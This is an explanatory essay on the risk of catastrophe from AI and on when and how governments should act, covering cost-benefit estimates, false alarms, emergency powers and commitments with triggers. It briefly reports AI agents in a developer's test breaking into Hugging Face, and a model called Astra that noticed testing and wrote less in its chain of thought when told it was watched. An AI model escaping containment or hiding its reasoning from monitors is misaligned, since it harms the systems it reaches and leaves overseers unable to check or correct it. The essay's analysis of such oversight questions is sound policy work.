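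This is a good objection to some arguments about AI, but not to the claim that the danger deserves attention. Even the sceptical superforecasters put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at about one in 260. That estimate may be poor, but it isn't tiny. The probability that a *particular measure* prevents a catastrophe is usually much smaller, so people should be suspicious of arguments that rely on it. Someone who thinks the danger has a 5% chance of being real still needs a reason to believe that a given law would reduce it.

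Very high stakes justify spending more, but they don't settle the question of timing either. If the harm H in the worked example becomes enormous, the cost of acting hardly matters, and early action is better whenever e1 is greater than q·e2. The badly aimed rule prevents 40% of the harm and late action prevents 60%, so if the chance of a usable warning is above two-thirds, a government that must choose between them should still wait.

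### The case without the far future

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the cost-benefit analysis US agencies already apply to road safety and pollution justifies governments doing much more to prevent catastrophes, even when it counts only American lives.

Combining published estimates of the risk from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI gives at least a 17% chance of a global catastrophe, meaning one that kills at least 5 billion people, over the next century. If the risk is constant, the chance over the next decade is about 1.85%. An average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

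Next they list measures that the US government could take for less than $400 billion over the decade. They assume that these would reduce the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, and that each American would have at least a five-in-nine chance of dying if one occurred. On average, the measures would then save about 181,500 American lives. At $7 million per life, the US Department of Transportation's lowest figure, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. If the entire benefit came after ten years, discounted at 7% a year, it would still be worth $646 billion. About $517 billion of that would go to Americans who are already alive.

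The least well-supported number is the 0.1 percentage point reduction in the chance of a catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley defend it by claiming that, in a large set of worlds like ours, the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. They call this a low bar and think 0.5 points is a better estimate, but they don't demonstrate either claim. Still, the measures would break even at about 0.06 points, so the 0.1 estimate could be somewhat too high without changing the conclusion.

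Most of the cost is for biological threats, and AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of it. On the same cautious assumptions, $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the risk of global catastrophe by about one part in 65,000. Agencies regularly weigh small probabilities when they decide whether to require safer cars, but they have accident statistics to work from, and there are none for AI catastrophes.

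Expensive restrictions are much harder to justify by the same method. Suppose, purely for illustration, that slowing frontier AI down cost the United States $3 trillion in lost growth. To be worthwhile, the slowdown would have to reduce the risk by nearly half a percentage point, about a quarter of the total 1.85% risk that Shulman and Thornley estimate for the decade. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in the next few years could easily believe that it would, but someone who trusts the superforecasters couldn't. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis therefore supports research and preparation across a wide range of views about the risk, but supports a slowdown only if the danger is fairly likely and the slowdown works.

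Shulman and Thornley prefer ordinary cost-benefit analysis partly because the alternative would demand too much. Many *longtermists*, people especially concerned with the long-term future, argue that extinction would be an overwhelming loss because it would prevent an enormous number of future lives. Governments acting on this premise alone would have to make extreme sacrifices for minuscule reductions in risk. They might build sealed underground colonies, or cut pensions and medical care to pay for more protection. Voters would reject such a programme, and Shulman and Thornley think cost-benefit analysis would reduce the risk of extinction by almost as much.

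The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the argument from the far future works even on its own terms. In *High risk, low reward*, he points out that preventing extinction this century is worth less if humanity will probably go extinct soon afterwards. If the risk is 20% in every century, the expected future is worth only four times as much as one century of human life, compared with nearly a thousand times as much if the risk is 0.1%. People who think the danger is very high therefore have less reason to expect an astronomically valuable future.

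The usual reply is that humanity is passing through a short "time of perils", after which the risk will fall to almost nothing. This can rescue the argument only if the dangerous period is short. Suppose the risk is 20% a century now and will fall to 0.1% later, and that some action reduces this century's risk from 20% to 18%. In Thorstad's model, the action is worth about 16 centuries of human life if the dangerous period lasts two centuries, but only a tenth of a century if it lasts 50. Thorstad doubts that greater wisdom or wealth will make humanity safe so quickly, since new technologies will probably bring new dangers.

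Yet a tenth of a century of human life is still an enormous amount, so Thorstad's argument barely weakens the ordinary case for prevention. Some longtermists also think that advanced AI could itself end the dangerous period, for example by letting a single authority manage every other risk. That possibility matters a great deal here, but Thorstad sets it aside as too large a question for his paper.

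## What can go wrong when people act early or treat AI as an emergency?

In the worked example, acting early cost a fixed amount. Real governments that act early on a danger can also injure people and pass laws that outlast the danger by decades.

### False alarms

In early 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a flu virus similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million Americans received the vaccine, but the pandemic never came, and officials stopped the programme that December because of a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By then they knew of 107 cases, six of them fatal, though some would have happened without the vaccine.

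Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, looked for more cases like this for the European Environment Agency. The agency's first collection of case studies contained only neglected warnings. Its editors had asked industry for examples of needless precaution but received none they thought suitable. Hansen and Tickner searched the literature, interviewed experts and gathered 88 cases that somebody had called needless regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had regulated and later science gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the suspected risk did not exist.

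| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The science was unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No government regulated | 11 | Claims that the MMR vaccine causes autism |
| Critics had considered only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in bacon |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu, 1976 |

The other three false alarms concerned saccharin, irradiated food and a maize disease. The paper concludes that false alarms are few and that fear of them is misplaced.

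The figure of four in 88 doesn't measure how often precaution is a mistake, because the 88 cases are complaints about regulation, mostly from a handful of critics, rather than a sample of regulations. These critics may have padded their lists with weak examples, such as global warming, and may have missed forgotten false alarms. The number of false alarms would also rise to 36 if the dangers in the 32 unsettled cases all proved absent and governments had regulated them all. And a ruinously expensive rule against a small but real risk wouldn't count as a false alarm. So the review is only weak evidence that false alarms are rare, though it is good evidence that critics of precaution exaggerate.

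It also covers only health and the environment, so it leaves out some of the best-known false alarms. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. Famines killed far fewer people than that, partly because farmers were planting better varieties of wheat and rice. Fear of overpopulation also did great harm. People who believe that millions are about to die can come to see cruelty as necessary. During India's state of emergency in the mid-1970s, the government sterilized about eight million people in a single year, many of them under pressure from officials. Ehrlich didn't cause this, since Indian officials had worried about population growth long before his book.

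Acting on a false alarm can still be a good decision. The 1968 flu pandemic cost the United States $3.9 billion. If we ignore inflation, spending $135 million was worthwhile if it had more than about a 3.5% chance of preventing similar losses, and many scientists thought a pandemic was a serious possibility. A better criticism is that Ford's advisers neglected a more cautious option. One of them suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. Waiting would have been safer if the vaccine could have been distributed faster, but the head of the Center for Disease Control reportedly thought distribution would take too long, since in 1957 people had received only about a quarter of the doses before the main outbreaks.

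### Crying wolf

A false alarm can also make people ignore the next warning. In Carnation, a town downstream of a dam in Washington state, the warning system went off by mistake several times. According to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, the mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and found that nobody else was coming.

Experiments suggest that false alarms moderately reduce people's trust in warnings and their willingness to follow them. In a University of Washington experiment, people decided whether to salt roads before a possible frost, with advice from a computer. One group received 29 false alarms in 45 recommendations to salt, and another received 38 in 56, according to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015). The second group trusted the warnings less and followed the advice less often. A single false alarm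 seems to do less damage. Mackie (2023), in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, says that people usually respond just as well to the next warning if they understand why the last one was wrong.

At least one alarm about AI looks false in hindsight. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2, a language model, because it feared misuse. It released the model that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 was weak by today's standards, and sceptics have often cited the episode when a company has called a newer model dangerous.

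But fear of crying wolf can keep people quiet about real dangers. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants. In one, Americans imagined being experts who believed there was a 5% chance of a deadly new virus within three years. A warning would lead to a $10 billion vaccine programme, which would be wasted if the virus never appeared. Participants rated their willingness to warn at 4.56 out of 7 if the public would know their names, and at 5.25 if they could stay anonymous. In another study, 500 AI researchers worried more about being criticised for warning of an unlikely, severe AI danger than for warning of a likely, moderate one, although the researchers had described both as equally important to prepare for.

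These were imagined situations, and the difference in willingness was modest. It might also be smaller among people whose careers now depend on warning about AI. Still, the fear of blame seems justified. In another study, even judges and lawyers thought a warning was less justifiable when the danger didn't materialize.

*The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* explains why this is unfair. The villagers call the boy an alarmist because no wolf appears, but when the chance of a wolf is 5%, there usually won't be one. If someone gives 5% warnings about 20 unrelated dangers and is right about every probability, there is still a 36% chance that none of them happens (0.95^20). It is also hard to expose someone whose warnings are wrong, because years can pass before anyone can tell a real 5% danger from an invented one. Caviola and his colleagues found that people blame someone less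 for a mistaken warning if it came with a probability at the start. That is a good reason for AI researchers who believe the risk is 10% to say so, even though predicting certain death gets more attention.

### Rules that outlive their reasons

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, argues in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that governments should let people try new technologies by default and deal with most harms as they appear. He thinks that basing policy on worst-case scenarios prevents the best outcomes. Dean Ball, who later advised the Trump White House on AI, worries that an agency that exists to control frontier models has a reason to keep finding dangers in them, and that industries threatened by AI have a reason to ask it for help.

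Genetically modified (GM) crops are a good test of this argument because Europe adopted rules on releasing GM organisms in 1990, before any GM food was on sale there. It made the rules stricter in 2001. In 2010 the European Commission reviewed 25 years of research it had funded and concluded that GM organisms were no riskier in themselves than conventionally bred plants. Yet European farmers still grow almost no GM crops. Hansen and Tickner classed GM organisms as unsettled, but Thierer and Ball fear this kind of rule, which remains strict after decades of mostly reassuring evidence.

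Nuclear power is a less clear case. Hansen and Tickner point out that by late 1975 utilities in the United States had already deferred 122 of 191 planned plants, mainly because borrowing had become expensive and demand for electricity was growing slowly. This was before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, which some critics blame, along with the excessive caution that followed, for ending the construction of nuclear plants in the country. Safety rules still added to the cost, especially when regulators changed them during construction, and this also had consequences for health. Markandya and Wilkinson (2007) estimated in *The Lancet* that European coal power kills about 25 people per terawatt-hour, mostly through air pollution. On those figures, a large reactor, which generates about 8 terawatt-hours a year, would prevent around 200 deaths a year if it replaced coal.

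People who favour early rules reply that a disaster would bring harsher ones. They usually cite Germany, which had just extended the lives of its nuclear reactors when the Fukushima accident happened in Japan in March 2011. The government shut eight reactors almost immediately and decided within months to close the rest. Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha later estimated that the closures caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, because coal plants replaced much of the lost power.

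But Germany regulated its reactors heavily before Fukushima, and this didn't prevent the panic. Early rules can spare an industry from harsh ones later only if they prevent the disaster or convince the public that the industry is safe. Laws passed after disasters aren't always bad. In 1937 a poisonous solvent in an untested medicine killed about 100 Americans, and the next year Congress passed a sensible law requiring companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them.

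### Mistaking what kind of technology AI is

Emergency measures can also do harm if they are designed for the wrong kind of danger. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. If they are right, policies meant to stop a superintelligence may make ordinary risks worse. For example, keeping advanced AI in the hands of a few companies would leave everyone else dependent on those companies, with weaker tools to defend themselves.

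The journalist Derek Thompson accepts much of what they say about jobs but not about safety. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he asks whether AI is normal. He argues that even its developers can't foresee all its abilities, so governments may have to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

Kapoor and Narayanan replied in May 2026 that the world has already tried to contain one abnormal technology, nuclear weapons, and that it was extremely expensive. Limiting their spread has taken an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military force. The effort worked to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make. Kapoor and Narayanan think AI has no equivalent bottleneck, since the main techniques are public. That seems too strong, because advanced chips are a bottleneck for training frontier models, though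 not for running a model that anyone can download.

They don't oppose every intervention. They think voluntary testing before release could give defenders time to prepare, and they call export controls on chips a modest measure. They also warn that governments that fail to strengthen society's defences may be forced into more burdensome and less effective restrictions. They agree with people who say that inaction now leads to harsh rules later, but disagree with them about what to do first.

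Two months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, Hugging Face had to fight off the attack with Chinese models because it couldn't use OpenAI's or Anthropic's frontier models. The Trump administration had made the American companies limit their models' cybersecurity abilities as a condition of release. The restriction was meant to prevent attacks, but it weakened Hugging Face's defence, as Kapoor and Narayanan would predict.

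The breach also counts against them, because their objection to burdening companies for harm that other people do doesn't apply here. The harm came from the developer's own test rather than from a criminal customer, so a rule requiring better containment would have fallen on the company responsible.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) also describes the breach in calm terms. The sociologist Charles Perrow introduced the term "normal accident" for failures that are bound to happen eventually in complicated systems whose parts affect one another quickly. He concluded that people should abandon some such technologies, including nuclear power, because their worst accidents would be unacceptable. AI could therefore need strict control even if its accidents are normal in Perrow's sense.

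The language of emergency can also mislead people about who is to blame. Fortune (2026) argues that phrases such as "going rogue" suit AI companies, because people who imagine an agent choosing to escape may forget that a company built it and decided how to contain it. The neuroscientist Anil Seth told the magazine that such language makes control harder. Legislators who think of a breach as an escape may look for ways to fight machines, when they might have considered liability and inspections if they had seen it as negligence. Both kinds of measure could be useful, but parliaments of the past century would have been familiar only with liability and inspections.

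### The people who would die waiting

If advanced AI would cure diseases, delaying it could lead to more deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", where the condition is ageing and disease. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, quotes Bostrom's reversal of the book title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*: "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". The argument surprised many readers because Bostrom had done more than almost anyone to make people worry about superintelligence.

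His simplest model considers only people alive today. Suppose they have 40 years left on average, and a safe superintelligence would raise this to 1,400. Building it gives them an average of 1,400 × (1 − p) years, where p is the chance that it kills everyone. This is more than 40 if p is below 97%.

The result depends heavily on the assumed 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised the average only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. The model also treats a 97% chance that everybody dies the same as the certain death of 97% of people so that the rest can live very long lives. Hardly anyone would accept the second. Finally, the model compares building superintelligence with never building it, but most people who call AI urgent want to build it later or more carefully.

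About 62 million people die each year, or three-quarters of a percent of everyone alive. If superintelligence would prevent nearly all of these deaths, a one-year pause would save more of the people now alive than it lost only if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. A pause that lowered the chance from 10% to 8% would save more than twice as many of them as it lost. But if another year lowered it by only a tenth of a point, far more of them would die because of the delay than would be saved by it.

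This is roughly why Bostrom doesn't recommend rushing all the way to full deployment. In many versions of his model, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) quotes his summary, "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The plan depends on developers recognizing when to pause and being able to keep a very capable system safely while they wait. If the main danger comes from AI systems that companies use internally to build more advanced ones, the pause might start too late.

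When Bostrom introduced *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he stressed that it leaves out important considerations, including the view that people should above all minimize the risk to humanity's whole future. Someone who counts future generations would accept a much longer delay for a small reduction in the risk of extinction. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads the paper as mostly in favour of rushing and finds that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. That reading is a little unfair, because Bostrom's approach can justify a delay of a year or more on reasonable figures.

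### Could faster progress be safer?

Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that faster growth can reduce the total risk of extinction, even if it raises the risk in the short term. One reason is that a dangerous stage of technology does less harm if humanity passes through it quickly. Another is that richer people are willing to give up more consumption for safety, so with faster growth, society spends enough on safety sooner.

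Suppose humanity has to spend 50 years at a level of technology that carries a 1% risk of extinction each year. The total risk is about 39%. If progress is twice as fast and the dangerous period lasts only 25 years, the total falls to 22%.

This works if the risk comes from the time people spend in a dangerous state, as with nuclear arsenals, but not if it comes from each new step. Suppose that getting through the period means building 50 new AI systems, each with a 1% chance of causing extinction. The total risk is again 39%, however quickly companies build them. If haste doubles the risk of each system to 2%, the total rises to 64%.

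Loss of control looks more like the second case, because much of the danger comes from building a more capable system before anyone knows how to control it. Engineered pandemics look more like the first, at least if AI would soon provide good defences. So faster progress might lower the risk from pandemics but raise the risk of losing control of AI. The benefit of faster progress also depends on governments spending more on safety as their citizens get richer, and a government that takes years to respond may increase its spending too late to help.

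### Rivals and incumbents

A country that acts early can fall behind one that doesn't. In 1969 President Nixon gave up biological weapons, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned them but didn't provide for inspections. Despite the treaty, the Soviet Union then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, employing tens of thousands of people.

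The United States lost little by this, because it had other weapons and Nixon's advisers thought germs were of limited military use. It might lose much more by giving up a lead in AI, so this objection is stronger for AI than it was for germs. But fear of a rival can itself be a false alarm. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had only a handful, but the United States still built about a thousand of one new type. If leaders hear that AI is an emergency, they may decide they have to win the race rather than slow it down.

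Many people in the industry want the US and China to slow down together. The New York Times' *When AI goes rogue* (2026) describes a July letter in which over 1,300 executives, researchers and engineers asked the US government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace" the most advanced AI. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), the philosopher says a treaty with China on superintelligence is possible. The biological weapons case suggests that such a treaty would need a way to detect cheating, which a government in a hurry might be tempted to leave out, as the negotiators did in 1972.

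Early rules can also protect the companies that are already ahead. A company with billions in revenue can easily afford a $10 million licence, but a firm of ten people can't. Europe's data protection law, which took effect in 2018, seems to have done something similar for a while. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that websites cut back on outside technology suppliers soon afterwards, and that the market for those suppliers became 17% more concentrated, with Google doing relatively well.

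Legislators can reduce this problem by exempting small firms. The strictest duties in California's AI law apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Exemptions work less well for rules that restrict the most capable models themselves, because a dangerous model is just as dangerous when a small company builds it. Opponents of regulation have commercial motives too. After the breach, Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organizations to promote open tools for security. Platformer considers it mostly a lobbying effort to protect open models from restrictions. A commercial motive on either side is a reason to check an argument carefully, but it doesn't show whether the argument is right.

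### Emergency powers

People who declare an emergency usually want governments to move faster than normal procedures allow. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and many members had little time to read it. Several of its surveillance powers were supposed to expire in 2005, but Congress kept renewing them, some until 2020. The government used one section to justify collecting the phone records of millions of Americans, and the public learned about this only in 2013.

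Officials could be tempted to misuse an emergency power over AI. An official who can block any model could punish a company for criticizing the president, or keep the best models for the security services. A government with the only access to very capable AI might also become hard to remove, which would itself be a catastrophe. The risk is smaller if officials have to give public reasons, courts can review their decisions and the power ends on a fixed date, though lawmakers can extend that date, as Congress repeatedly did with parts of the Patriot Act.

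Critics also fear that talk of catastrophe will distract people from harm that AI is already doing, such as discrimination and fraud. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three survey experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe, but didn't make them less worried about immediate harms. The two concerns might still compete for legislators' limited time. But the same people often raise both. Senator Bernie Sanders, for example, wants to ban superintelligence and has spent years warning about lost jobs and harm to children.

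### Deadlines that pass

On 16 September 2026 Sanders hosted a closed briefing on AI for members of Congress. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, was one of the speakers. When asked how long Congress had to act, he said, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year" (NDTV Profit, *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act*, 2026). His reasons were that researchers who once expected superintelligence in 30 or 50 years now expect it in a few, and that AI has begun to design better AI.

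Hinton's statement was a spoken answer to reporters, not a worked-out forecast. He gave a time by which Congress should act but did not predict a disaster on any date. News reports soon confused the deadline with a prediction. The headline of *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실* (2026), from the South Korean broadcaster SBS, says that without safeguards people will probably lose control within a year. If September 2027 passes without a disaster, many people will remember Hinton as wrong.

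The same thing happened with the climate. In 2018 the IPCC reported that limiting warming to 1.5°C would mean cutting CO2 emissions by about 45% by 2030. Campaigners and newspapers turned this into "12 years to save the planet". *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama et al., 2019) urged the IPCC to challenge the idea publicly. Each tenth of a degree makes things somewhat worse, but a deadline suggests that the harm arrives suddenly. When the date passes, some people decide that the warning was false and others that it's too late to bother. The geographer Mike Hulme, who co-wrote the paper, has also argued that declaring a climate emergency makes one goal crowd out others, such as reducing poverty, and makes extreme measures look reasonable.

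In 2017 seven prominent figures wrote in *Nature* that the world had three years to safeguard the climate. They warned that the Paris temperature goals would become "almost unattainable" if emissions didn't start falling by 2020, according to Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020). Emissions didn't fall for long, and UNEP now says the world will exceed 1.5°C. The warning was about right for that goal, but it wasn't useful once the deadline had passed. By 2024 some researchers were calling the Paris Agreement "dead", Axios reported, even though projected warming had fallen since governments signed it.

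Deadlines are more defensible for AI, because permanently losing control of it would be a point of no return. But setting a single date implies that somebody knows when that point will come, and nobody does. Hinton's own record shows the risk of naming a date. In 2016 he said people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train and hire radiologists.

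The sense of emergency also did little to speed up Congress. Sanders invited members of both parties, but SBS reports that John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican who came. Kennedy said even a 1% chance of AI endangering humanity should be taken seriously. He had separately asked the Senate to pass his own bill on AI shutdowns by unanimous consent, which skips the usual debate, but a single objection from Rand Paul, another Republican, blocked it.

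## If time may be short, what should be done first?

A student who starts a doctorate in AI policy today may be a valuable adviser in 2032 but will be little help in 2028. Anyone who wants to prevent dangerous AI faces some version of this problem, because which work helps most often depends on how soon such AI arrives.

### When is an hour of work worth most?

In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Toby Ord considered when work on existential risks, which threaten humanity's whole future, does the most good. One reason to wait is what he calls *nearsightedness*. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take. Someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer may learn afterwards that another part of the problem mattered more, that a law would have achieved more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord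 thought specific research done in 2014 could plausibly be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

Other kinds of work also benefit from an early start. *Course setting* should come early because a movement heading in the wrong direction wastes less effort the sooner somebody notices. *Self-improvement*, such as training or gaining political influence, should come early too, since people then have longer to use the results. *Growth* means using work now to get more work later. Ord suggested that an hour spent building a movement might produce a hundred hours of work in the future, though he warned that a movement that grows too fast can lose its values or collapse.

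Ord's last consideration was *serial depth*. Some research has to be done in sequence, however many people work on it, just as builders can't start the tenth floor of a skyscraper until they have finished the ninth. Ord was least certain about this consideration. The business examples he knew suggested that a head start of a couple of years at most was enough.

In 2014, Ord concluded that people should spend the following decade mainly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leave more of the research on specific dangers until later. He relied partly on a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. That decade is now over, and some forecasters expect AI to automate its own research next year. Ord's reasoning therefore supports much more direct work today than it did then.

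Cotton-Barratt (2023) argues in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that people should also give early scenarios more attention than their probability would justify. If AI becomes dangerous soon, far fewer people will have worked on the problem than if it becomes dangerous late, so each of them will have made a larger difference. He therefore thinks people may be doing too little about the early scenarios, even though they are unlikely, because nobody will have time to address them later.

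An example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose there is a 20% chance that dangerous AI arrives in two years and a 50% chance that it arrives in ten, with the other 30% for later or never. A hundred people work on prevention throughout. Suppose also that returns are logarithmic, so that each doubling of the total work does the same amount of good. An extra year of one person's work is then worth 1/W, where W is the total number of worker-years by the time the danger arrives. Multiplying by the probability gives:

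| Arrival | Chance | Total work by then | Value of one more worker-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 2 years | 20% | 200 worker-years | 0.2/200 = 0.0010 |
| In 10 years | 50% | 1,000 worker-years | 0.5/1,000 = 0.0005 |

The early case is less than half as likely, but work on it is worth twice as much. If the field grows enough to reach 3,000 worker-years in ten years, work on the early case is worth six times as much.

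Recruiting can reverse the result. If somebody spends a year recruiting and training people who do ten worker-years of useful work by year ten, that year is worth 0.005 in the late case, five times the value of a year of direct work on the early case. Recruiting is worth more than direct work as long as it produces more than two worker-years of useful work by year ten.

The logarithm also assumes that even a rushed effort achieves something. If making AI safe takes ten years of research in which each step depends on the last, then 200 worker-years done in two years may achieve almost nothing, and only more time would help in the early case.

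### The case for patience

Patient donors can invest their money and spend it once they know more. Ord pointed out in 2014 that, with a real return of a few percent a year, money would buy twice as much work after two or three decades. In the example, money saved for the late case has to double within ten years to do as much good as money spent now on the early case. That takes a real return of about 7% a year, which is hard to count on. A donor could still do better by waiting if the research available in ten years is much better targeted, but the savings would be no use if the danger came within two years.

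In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord argues that experts disagree so much about when AI will transform the world that nobody should plan around a single date. His own median was 2038, with an 80% chance that the date falls between three and a hundred years away. He criticizes ministers who respond to this uncertainty by picking whichever date suits them, and compares them to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as though it won't. He also thinks it is a mistake to wait for the uncertainty to clear, because it probably won't clear until the events are upon us, when only blunt and hasty measures remain.

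Ord wants governments and universities to do more to prepare for transformative AI arriving early. But he suspects that people who already work on AI safety focus too much on early arrival and neglect projects that take five years or more. A book, for example, takes about five years to have much influence. Ord gave a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI would arrive within that time, which left a book with 80% of its expected value. He guesses that when somebody's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will remain the best about half the time once they allow for the chance that AI arrives early. Some slow projects have been very successful. When the researcher Allan Dafoe first described "AI governance" to Ord ten years ago, Ord didn't know what he was talking about. The field now has hundreds of practitioners.

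A longer wait would also change which plans make sense. By 2035 other companies may lead the industry, China may make its own advanced chips, and widespread unemployment may have transformed the politics of AI. Ord therefore advises people planning for the long term to rely less on whoever runs the companies and governments now, and to avoid claims that will discredit them if nothing dramatic happens for years.

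The first reply under the essay accepts most of this but says most people should still concentrate on preparing for AI to arrive early. It gives a 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. It argues that work aimed at an early arrival is usually still useful if AI arrives later, while work aimed at a later arrival is less often useful if AI comes early. This argument is convincing for better security or tests for hidden aims, but less so for a campaign built around a deadline.

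By the reply's figures, a five-year book project would keep only half its value. A book slightly better than its author's next best option would then not be worth writing, but one three times better still would be. So the right balance depends on a person's skills as well as the forecast. A security engineer can help within months, but someone good at building institutions might do more good by spending the next decade building one.

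### Which measures need an early start?

Governments face a similar choice. They should start with measures that take a long time to set up, that they can easily undo, or that would be useful anyway. The entries in this table are rough judgements, because governments have tried some of these measures only briefly and others not at all.

| Measure | Time to build | How hard to undo | Sensible if the danger is distant? |
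|---|---|---|---|
| Government expertise | Months to open an institute, years to build a strong staff | Too easy | Yes |
| Incident reporting | About a year by law | Easy | Yes |
| Outside audits | Months if voluntary, longer with good standards | Easy | Mostly |
| Emergency powers | A year or more to pass, days to use | Often hard | Yes, with strict limits |
| Commitments with triggers | Months to write, longer to find good tests | Fairly easy | Yes |
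| Societal adaptation | Years | Rarely any need | Yes |
| Pacing | Weeks for one company, probably years for several countries | Easy to end, but rivals may have caught up | Probably not |
| Prohibition | Probably years | Hard | No |

Governments should build expertise first because most of the other measures depend on it. A government that receives an incident report needs somebody who can tell whether it matters. Incident reporting should also come early, since it takes few resources and reveals problems that outsiders would otherwise hear about months later, as they did with the first of Anthropic's breaches.

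Audits are of little use if the duties they check are weak. In June Amodei proposed that developers publish regular risk reports and engage at least one independent evaluator. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports independent audits of risk reports but doubts that a law could specify them so that a reluctant company couldn't game them. He says Anthropic itself has written one framework to satisfy California's law and keeps another for its real policy. If he is right, a government should first train people who can judge a risk report, and only then rely on the audits.

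Officials may misuse emergency powers, which is another reason to write them into law before an emergency. A legislature that isn't in a panic has time to add court review and an expiry date.

*Societal adaptation* means making society harder to harm, whatever AI systems can do. Hospitals can replace old software and keep backups offline, power companies can keep manual controls, and health agencies can test sewage for new viruses and store masks. These measures also protect against ordinary criminals and natural pandemics, so hardly any of the money would be wasted if dangerous AI never came. But thousands of organizations have to act, and many will be slow. Adaptation also works better against criminals using AI than against a very capable system that has escaped control, because such a system might persuade people to take the defences down.

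### Commitments with triggers

A government or company can also decide in advance what it will do if AI reaches a stated level of ability. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes a version for companies. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities, and each time a model fails, its developer pauses some of its work and the other developers pause related work. They resume once they have adequate safeguards. Hassabis has proposed a similar plan with government involvement. According to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*, companies would share new models with a standards body 30 days before launch, and could coordinate a slowdown if the body found major risks.

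Triggers let people agree on a policy even if they disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive. Someone who expects it in 2050 gives up very little by promising to stop if a model can design a pathogen next year, because they don't expect that to happen.

The trigger has to come early enough, though. Suppose that models become dangerous at a time horizon of 80 hours and a company needs a year to build the security they require. If the horizon doubles every four months, the trigger has to be three doublings lower, at 10 hours. If progress becomes twice as fast, the trigger has to be six doublings lower, at an hour and a quarter. These numbers are invented, but they show that the faster AI improves, the more harmless a model will look when companies have to start preparing for its successors.

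The tests are another weak point. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) says nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds for when a model needs extra caution, but they have no common benchmark. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra could detect about half the time that it was being tested. When testers told it that someone was reading its *chain of thought*, the written log of its reasoning, it wrote much less there. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and the company released it anyway.

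A trigger can't work if a model can avoid setting it off, so governments could add triggers that don't depend on the model's cooperation, such as the computing power used in training or a serious incident. They could also protect the methods of checking that still work. Ord says in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* that governments should immediately ban AI whose chain of thought people can't monitor. This ban would be much narrower and easier to reverse than an international ban on superintelligence, which even its supporters concede would mean giving up some of AI's benefits and the American lead.

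### Slow down now, or save the brakes for later?

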